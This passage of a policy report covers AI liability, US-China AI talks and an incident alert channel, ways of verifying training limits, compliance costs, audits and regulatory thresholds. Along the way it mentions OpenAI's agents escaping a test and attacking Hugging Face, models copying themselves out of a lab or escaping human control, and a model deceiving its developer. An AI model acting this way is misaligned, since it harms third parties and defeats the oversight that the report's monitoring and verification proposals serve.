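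The person who alters a model may be anonymous or have no money, so a rule that makes only that person pay will often leave the victim with nothing and give the developer little reason to be careful. Making the original developer pay for every later misuse could end open releases that help far more people than they harm. A court could instead consider what the developer knew at release, including how easily its own testers could remove the safeguards and how dangerous the model was without them. Trout's proposed exclusive liability would make matters worse, because a company that knowingly removed safeguards could escape paying for a catastrophe.

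### What liability can deter

Liability works best when victims can identify the developer, the developer can afford the damages, and a court can act in time. These conditions hold for some AI harms much better than for others:

| Harm | Likely deterrence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Fairly strong | The conversation records survive, and the developer can pay |
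| A developer's own agents hack another company | Moderate | Records may identify the agents, but the law on unintended hacking is unclear |
| A criminal uses an altered open model | Weak | The victim may never learn which model it was |
| An accident costs $1 trillion | Weak | The loss far exceeds available insurance and most developers' assets |
| An AI system permanently escapes human control | Close to none | No court may be able to award or collect damages |

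Compulsory insurance could strengthen deterrence in the fourth row, up to the amount of cover, but not in the fifth.

Cyber insurance offers some hope that insurers can learn which precautions to require. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers raised their prices and began to require clients to use stronger login checks. By then they had seen enough similar attacks to learn which precautions worked. A single AI catastrophe would not provide such a record, though frequent smaller incidents might.

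The evidence for the incentive approach would be stronger if an insurer offered a frontier developer tens of billions of dollars of cover, with a large discount for a specific safeguard, and the developer adopted that safeguard. It would be stronger still if a developer delayed a release because its insurer objected. If developers moved dangerous work into small companies with few assets, that would be evidence against the approach. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small firms had multiplied in hazardous American industries as the threat of liability grew, apparently because large companies wanted to protect their own assets from claims. If a strict liability law for AI passes, researchers could check which company in each corporate group trains and runs the models, and how much it could pay in damages.

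## Will rival governments cooperate, and can they check each other?

The case for an international agreement depends on whether rival governments are willing to make one and able to check that the others comply. Their willingness became easier to judge in autumn 2026, when the United States and China held talks on AI and promised to warn each other about incidents, but then gave different accounts of what else they had agreed.

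### What Washington and Beijing published

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That dialogue was the first under Trump, but US and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, without issuing a joint statement.

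The two governments' accounts of the later meetings overlap only in part:

| Date | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September, Washington | Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" and says China does too | Xi wants to continue the dialogue, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control |
| 26 September, after the summit | The two sides will set up a channel for AI incidents | The two sides will set up a channel for AI incidents |
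| 19–20 November, Shenzhen | Trump says both leaders favour minimum guardrails, and Bessent says they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi wants closer coordination against AI safety risks and wants AI to remain under human control |

The incident channel is the firmest result because both governments announced it. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also scheduled another AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's official English report from Shenzhen still called it artificial intelligence.

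The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is much weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned them in an NBC interview and said the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

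AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions Bessent gave of the military agreement. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An officer who approved an operation but let AI choose the targets would satisfy the second version but not the first. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

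China's silence isn't a denial, and Xi's words about human control are compatible with what Bessent described. But after the May summit, the White House also said that Trump and Xi had agreed on Iran and North Korea, and Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). When only one party describes an agreement, it is hard to hold the other to it.

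None of these commitments is legally binding. They do not limit the training or release of any model, and they contain no penalties.

### A hotline needs someone to answer it

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would help even governments that distrust each other, since neither gains if the other misjudges a dangerous model. But a week later, the two governments had still not publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

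The Cold War is a close precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Their hotline dates from 1963, and operators test it every hour. China and the United States have had less success. When the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

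A government may also prefer to keep an accident secret. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI system that escapes its developer's control emits nothing that neighbouring countries could measure, so the government concerned could stay silent for much longer.

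A government may be tempted to stay silent about an incident because an alert gives its rival information. Reporting that a model copied itself out of a laboratory, for example, reveals that the laboratory has a model capable of this. In the race models described earlier, news that a competitor is close behind can make both sides less careful. An alert could avoid much of this problem by describing the fault and how to test for it, but not the model's other abilities.

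The American proposal covered AI incidents related to national security, but it is also unclear which incidents would count. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California concluded that the attack fell below its own reporting threshold. American officials might not have reported it to Beijing either, although Chinese developers could have learned something from it.

### Chips, models and export licences

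Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The most advanced chip that China may buy, under licence, is still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the company's second tier. In June, the US government had already restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

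China has begun to build its own export controls. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the rules would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

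The two governments have mostly kept these disputes out of their talks on safety. American officials left chip controls out of the September AI talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that the trade boards Trump and Xi created in May also exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. Keeping the issues separate protects a modest agreement from the larger dispute, but it also means that neither side can offer what the other most wants. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests, and an American negotiator who cannot discuss them has little to offer in exchange for a limit on Chinese training runs.

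Whether the controls help or hurt cooperation depends partly on how long they work. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. If so, the United States has something valuable to offer, and most of the world's advanced chips will keep coming from companies whose sales it can trace. But he also said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply. Each chip China makes for itself reduces the value of an American offer and is one more that American records don't cover.

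The controls also affect how each government judges the other's intentions. A Chinese official who already suspects that Washington wants to win whatever the consequences will see the controls as confirmation. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Both governments may want to be in an assurance game while giving each other reasons to think they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

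### Bodies that advise and bodies that decide

Other governments have been cooperating on AI for longer, mostly by studying it together:

| Body | Who takes part | Powers | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | None, and it recommends no policies | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates |
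| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | None over states or companies | A yearly assessment that does not prescribe policy |
| UN global dialogue on AI governance | All member states, with companies and civil society | Discussion only | Summaries of meetings |
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024, without China | None over its members or developers | Shared methods and joint tests |
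| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | None | Voluntary declarations and company pledges |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, led by China, without any major Western democracy | Aims to share AI, not to police it | Launched in July 2026 |

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. It sorts claims about AI into what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody knows, so governments can at least argue from the same evidence. But sharing evidence doesn't ensure that they agree on policy. Bengio, the report's chair, told *Time* that the United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second.

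The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025 and confined both to non-military uses of AI. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. In September Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The panel can still inform other member states, but it can't demand data from developers, and the United States, which voted against its members, has authority over most of the leading ones.

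The institutes' network does more practical work. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on a version of Meta's Llama model and found that small differences in set-up could affect the scores. Later exercises covered about ten languages and AI agents that carry out tasks. This work matters for any treaty that restricts models above some level of danger, because inspectors in different countries would need to get the same result from the same model. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". China has its own association of AI safety institutions but remains outside the network.

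More countries have signed the declarations from AI summits as the declarations have become less demanding. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. China did not join the Seoul declaration of May 2024, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with more than 80 other countries, but it was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading AI's benefits. Companies made the most specific commitments, at the Seoul summit, and developers have since weakened some of them.

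At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed going further in three steps. Governments would first make small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the last step. Some countries distrust this approach. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology to others. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that closed American models had refused to help his staff fight off OpenAI's agents, so they had used an open model from China.

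### Thirteen years to begin negotiating

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they had discussed the subject for 13 years, and experts now have two years to write a text, but nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

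The conference works by consensus, so a single government can hold up all the others. A smaller group can move faster, especially after a scare. The nuclear notification convention took five months, and in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. But their governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s and had already worked through many of the technical questions. Preparing verification methods before governments are willing to use them may therefore save years.

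### Five ways to check on a rival

Verification would have to combine several methods, because each of them leaves a different gap:

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who bought large numbers of AI chips, and which chips are missing | Smuggled and secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | In part, as company records and export licences |
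| Power use and satellite images | Large data centres, including new construction | Small sites, and the purpose of the computation | Yes, though not as part of an AI agreement |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips or training at declared sites | Undeclared sites, and activity that leaves no records | Not under any international AI agreement |
| Hardware that reports its own use | A chip's rough location and perhaps what it computes | Older or altered chips, and those from suppliers outside the system | Basic versions do, but none that rival states trust |
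| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and deliberate deception | Projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or poorly informed | National protections only |

Verification starts with chip records because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, the memory inside them and the machines that produce them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hoping to find rogue data centres is a poor strategy and recommends tracking the chips instead. An inspector who knows that a factory made 100,000 chips but can account for only 90,000 has reason to ask about the other 10,000 even before finding a hidden data centre.

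Existing records of AI chips are nowhere near good enough for governments to check each other. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran together at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in SB 53, in about three weeks. The smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, but the range is so wide that no one can rule out much.

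Satellite images show large buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines, and researchers at Epoch AI already use them, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of the biggest data centres. The images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues suggest that measurements of power, heat and network traffic from just outside a data centre could give some clues. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step and exchanging data, while demand from customers rises and falls during the day. A cheat might disguise the pattern, but this would waste computing power.

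Inspectors could count chips and examine records of what the chips had done. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it. They could check a random sample. If 5% of the records were false, each random check would have a 95% chance of missing them, so 59 independent checks would all miss them only about 5% of the time (0.95^59). If only 1% were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks for the same confidence. These checks would not detect training on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

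Chips could also report their own location and activity. To find out roughly where a chip is, a trusted computer sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. Other designs would record what a chip does, prevent it from joining a large cluster, or let an authority switch it off.

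Such features frighten the countries that would have to rely on them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied building any. A government that lets a rival's supplier install an off switch in its data centres could lose the use of them in a war. Both sides would need to inspect the chip's design and check that the factory had followed it. The owner also keeps the chip in its own building, where it can spend as long as it likes tampering with it.

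Insiders can reveal things that monitoring equipment can't detect, such as a plan to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it, so even a large secret project may run for many years before someone exposes it. California protects some AI staff who report dangers to American authorities, but an employee in either country who told the rival government about a secret project might go to prison.

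### Why low limits are hard to check

The lower an agreement sets its limit on training, the smaller the cluster that can break it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed and uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. If it runs at 40% of full speed, a developer who wants to finish within 90 days needs the following:

| Computation used in training | H100 chips needed | Power needed |
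|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | About 325 | 0.46 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,250 | 4.6 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 32,500 | 46 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 325,000 | 460 megawatts |

A 460-megawatt site is hard to hide from a satellite, but one that uses less than half a megawatt could be an ordinary office building. Its chips would cost about $10 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Yet a site that small could carry out a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which their proposed treaty would ban training altogether. This explains why they would require countries to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100s and to power off any chips whose use nobody can verify, with inspectors making sure they stay off.

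Better algorithms make it easier to hide a training run. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency cited earlier, a model that takes 46 megawatts to train today would take about 5 in two years and 0.6 in four. More efficient chips would reduce these figures further. A government that was cheating could also train for 900 days instead of 90 with a tenth of the chips, or divide the work among several small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses limiting how quickly groups of chips can exchange data, because training across them normally requires a lot of communication. Training methods that need less communication would make that limit less effective.

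How much this matters depends on what the agreement is for. If the United States and China want only to stop each other from gaining a decisive lead, they can tolerate some small hidden clusters. At the same rate of improvement, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be about four years behind. But if both countries stopped at a low limit, a hidden project would no longer be behind anyone. A global halt on superintelligence therefore needs much stricter verification than an agreement to slow a race that relies on very large data centres.

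Limits on training also don't cover how models are used afterwards. A developer that stops training new models could still run thousands of copies of an existing one to do research, and its data centre would look just as busy from outside. Future AI might also help a cheat find gaps in the monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that resists highly capable AI adversaries.

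### How to inspect without exposing secrets

An inspector who can tell what a cluster is training may also learn the developer's training methods. The data centre might hold customers' private information, military work and the weights of a model worth billions of dollars. Knowing its location and layout would help someone plan an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because monitoring that reveals enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to endanger a country that complies.

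Nuclear inspectors have also worked on how to check a rival's claims without learning its secrets. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could measure a sealed container of nuclear material and display only whether it met an agreed standard. Inspectors would not see the measurements, which could have revealed a warhead's design. An AI version might rerun a sample of a training record inside a sealed computer and report only whether the record was accurate.

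The hard part is building a computer that both governments trust. If either China or the United States supplies it, officials from the other country will worry that it copies the model. The two governments could buy the parts at random from ordinary shops, take some apart to look for hidden functions, and destroy the computer after each use. The nuclear equipment worked in demonstrations but never entered routine use, so a technical solution may still fail for political reasons.

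### What nuclear arms control achieved

The history of arms control suggests starting with whatever is easiest to see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which their satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with those satellites. They first agreed to thorough inspections on each other's territory in 1987. The New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. An AI agreement could begin with data centres of several hundred megawatts and extend to smaller ones as trust and technology improved.

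The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging in other respects. A missile silo has one purpose, but the same chips can switch from diagnosing diseases to training a weapon within hours. A few hidden warheads hardly change the balance between countries that own thousands, whereas a single hidden model can be dangerous, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections. However, enriching uranium takes specialised machines with few other uses, unlike AI chips.

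Verification also depends on the cooperation it is meant to support. Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic. They never resumed, because Russia no longer wanted the inspectors back, not because the methods had failed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Signs that cooperation is working

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. The easiest improvement they could make there would be to publish identical texts. If both governments wrote down what "human involvement" in a military decision requires, each could at least accuse the other of violating that requirement.

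The first signs of progress on the incident channel would be named offices, a list of reportable events and regular test messages. Stronger evidence would be a government's alert about its own model, followed by tests in the other country and a repaired fault. Much of this could stay secret, but the governments could publish how many alerts they sent and how quickly the other side replied. If the channel carried only accusations about the other country's models, that would suggest the governments were using it to further their rivalry.

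The United States and China could practise verification at little risk. Their institutes could first run the same tests on a model that anyone can download, which would expose no secrets, and compare the results. Each country could then let the other's inspectors count the chips in one chosen data centre that does no military work. If they can't agree on that count, they aren't ready to monitor a limit on training.

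A government with no intention of slowing down could easily take all of these steps. The best evidence that a government does intend to slow down would be a sacrifice that its rival could see, such as delaying a valuable model or leaving chips switched off because it had promised to.

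## What do safety rules cost, and can they backfire?

A government that restrains its own developers before a rival does will want to know how much the rules cost those developers. Advocates of light rules expect a heavy burden and little added safety. Most estimates put the cost of disclosure far below what a frontier developer spends on one model, but they predate the laws now in force, and none is based on a developer's accounts.

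### What compliance costs a developer

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. Trade groups replied that this figure was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. Their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. Rinehart used the same method on an early version of New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025).

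Supporters of regulation have made their own cost estimates. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the European law. It assumed San Francisco salaries, five extra staff for several months, and an outside evaluation that the model fails the first time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which advocates making audits standard, gives rough prices for audits of different depths.

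| Who made the estimate | Duty | Cost to one developer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Quarterly reports | 333 hours a year, if 15 companies report | The cost in dollars |
| Rinehart, using chatbots | New York's bill of June 2025 | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Any data from companies |
| The Future Society | Evaluations and documents under a draft EU law | About €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP | Testing that developers already did, and delays |
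| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Outside audit | $300,000–600,000 for a light audit, $1 million or more for a deeper one, several million a year for continuous access | The developer's own staff time |

Opponents have offered few figures. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, told legislators on behalf of the trade association NetChoice that audit costs were unknown and potentially high, but gave no number. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counted only the state's costs for SB 53, including about $2 million a year for eight Justice Department staff.

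Even under pessimistic assumptions, the total cost is small. At $395 an hour, the highest contractor's rate that Rinehart quotes, 2,810 hours would cost $1.1 million. A $2 million audit would bring the total to about $3 million, or 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that a training run at the law's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, so $3 million might be 4% of the cost of such a run. It would be 0.3% of the $1 billion that Amodei predicted for models trained in 2024, a forecast quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

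These figures could be far off. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork burdens and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The largest cost missing from the figures is probably that of delay. If a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add 10% to it, each week's delay costs about $19 million, six times the yearly compliance bill above. SB 53 need not delay a release, because it lets a developer publish its report the same day. A licensing system could cause delay, so estimates of the cost of disclosure are a poor guide to the cost of binding limits.

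### What happened after Europe's data protection law

Critics often cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It applies to any company in the world that handles the personal data of people in the EU and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in European and American technology start-ups from January 2014 to April 2019. European ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month than expected from the American comparison, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data.

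This method uses American deals to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. If an investor moves a deal from Paris to Boston, Europe loses one and America gains one, so the gap grows by two even though total investment is unchanged. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors did shift towards ventures nearer to them. They also invested more often alongside European partners, which offset part of the decline. But the first study found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world excluding the United States, so moves to America are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

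The effect on apps looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the law took effect, about a third of available apps disappeared and 47.2% fewer new ones arrived. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. Using a model of the market, the economists estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy. Since GDPR applies worldwide, the study had few unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes in the market may explain part of the fall.

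The evidence on market concentration is more mixed. Garrett Johnson and colleagues tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. In the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised a measure of concentration by 17%. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

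A law that covers only a few very large developers should have different effects from GDPR. A compliance bill of $10,000 can drive an app that earns $5,000 a year off the market, whereas $3 million hardly matters to a company with $500 million in revenue. GDPR also restricted a source of income, while SB 53 doesn't restrict what a developer may sell. In a survey by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of the German app developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue after GDPR.

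Two of the lessons may still apply. One suggested reason for the fall in investment is that nobody knew what regulators would accept. Bos made the same complaint about the Illinois bill, which would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk but did not specify whether a 0.1% chance was reasonable. And with only about five leading AI developers, losing even one would matter far more than losing one app.

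### Audits that satisfy the law and inform nobody

The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit requirement into law on 6 July 2026, and the duty starts in January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Bos had objected that there were no agreed standards for such audits and no recognised way to certify auditors. Bos argued that even with both, the audits would be "theater", because the bill left terms such as "unreasonable" risk undefined. One legislator complained that his next-door neighbour could be an auditor. Capitol Wolf reports that amendments then specified who could conduct the audits and what they should cover. OpenAI, which the law covers, endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The company presumably thinks it can comply.

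The complaint about standards is still fair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits and noted that developers' safety frameworks typically set no numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what would violate a framework under California's law. An auditor may therefore have few definite criteria to check against.

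The outside review of the Hugging Face attack shows how limited an independent check can be. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public. This review would have satisfied a law that required only "an independent review".

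One remedy is to specify what auditors must receive. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small neural networks, varying how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computation it had. More questions and computation helped most in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for a different one. Most of the audited models were tiny, but the result suggests that a legislature should decide what an audit is for before it decides what access to require.

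Deeper audits also need methods that auditors don't yet have. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At the third, they could detect most concealment, but the proposal calls that level at least very difficult today. If a law required it immediately, companies might buy a less thorough audit and label it as third-level.

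### Details that help attackers and rivals

Publishing a weakness can help the people who want to exploit it. In March 2017 a US government agency warned of a flaw in widely used web software. Two days later, attackers were scanning the systems of the credit bureau Equifax for it, and they eventually stole data on more than 140 million people. But Equifax could also have used the warning to fix the flaw, since a repair was already available.

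SB 53 deals with this risk by allowing redactions and keeping some reports confidential. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) objects even to having to justify redactions. The trade group doesn't cite an attack that relied on a published safety report, and a general reason such as "cybersecurity" reveals little. Auditors' access is a more serious concern, because people can extract training data or imitate a model just by querying it many times. Secure computing environments could let auditors run tests without copying anything. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but so far only on small systems that customers don't use.

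Confidentiality can distort competition. The White House decided not to publish its framework for voluntary reviews. Industry sources told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not take part because they knew too little about it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. The government could avoid much of this distortion by publishing the standard that models must meet while keeping the test questions secret.

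### Reasons not to look

A duty to report dangers can discourage people from looking for them. American sellers of older homes must disclose any lead paint they know about, but they don't have to test for it, so a seller can avoid having to disclose lead paint by not testing.

Suppose a safety test costs a developer $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault. Finding the fault would save the developer $20 million in later trouble, but reporting it would cost $30 million in delays and bad publicity. The expected benefit is $2 million and the expected cost, including the test itself, is $4 million, so the developer skips the test. If a safe harbour, such as protection from fines for prompt reports, reduced the cost of reporting to $5 million, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and the test would be worthwhile.

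Chemical companies have responded to a similar offer. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency capped fines for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and the agency received more than 10,000 studies. However, the offer was lenient towards companies that had broken the law, and it could recover only studies that had been done. Requiring a minimum set of tests would address the missing studies, but developers might then do only those tests.

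SB 53 protects testing more narrowly, by not counting a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) notes that legislators also restricted some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. Both changes make it less risky for a developer to investigate, but the second also removes early warnings. Exempting everything that happens during testing would be unsafe too, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test.

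### Thresholds that miss the danger

Any threshold based on size will exempt some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned of both errors. CCIA adds that small companies can also build risky models. But covering small companies would impose costs on them that other critics of these laws want them to avoid.

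Distillation makes the problem harder, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and obtain much of its ability with far less computation. New York's original bill covered such models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final law uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. This spares companies a second set of definitions, but any gap in California's thresholds now exists in New York too.

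Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. In 2025, investors reportedly valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion before it had a product. SB 53's heavier duties would not apply to such a company, however powerful its models, until its revenue passed $500 million. A test that also counted research spending, as Anthropic proposes, would be harder to avoid.

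Thresholds that officials can update would help as training becomes more efficient. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore. The earlier version would have kept the law more current, but it would also have let an official extend it to smaller companies without a vote.

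### Rules written in a hurry

A government may intervene even when it has no safety rules. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials privately admit that a completely hands-off approach is untenable, and fears of cyberattacks pushed them into "improvised regulation" twice in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the first time, they used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models effectively off the market. If a model earned $10 million a day, a two-week suspension would cost its developer $140 million, or more than 45 years of compliance at $3 million a year. With published rules, Anthropic could have known beforehand what it had to prove, though the suspension might still have happened.

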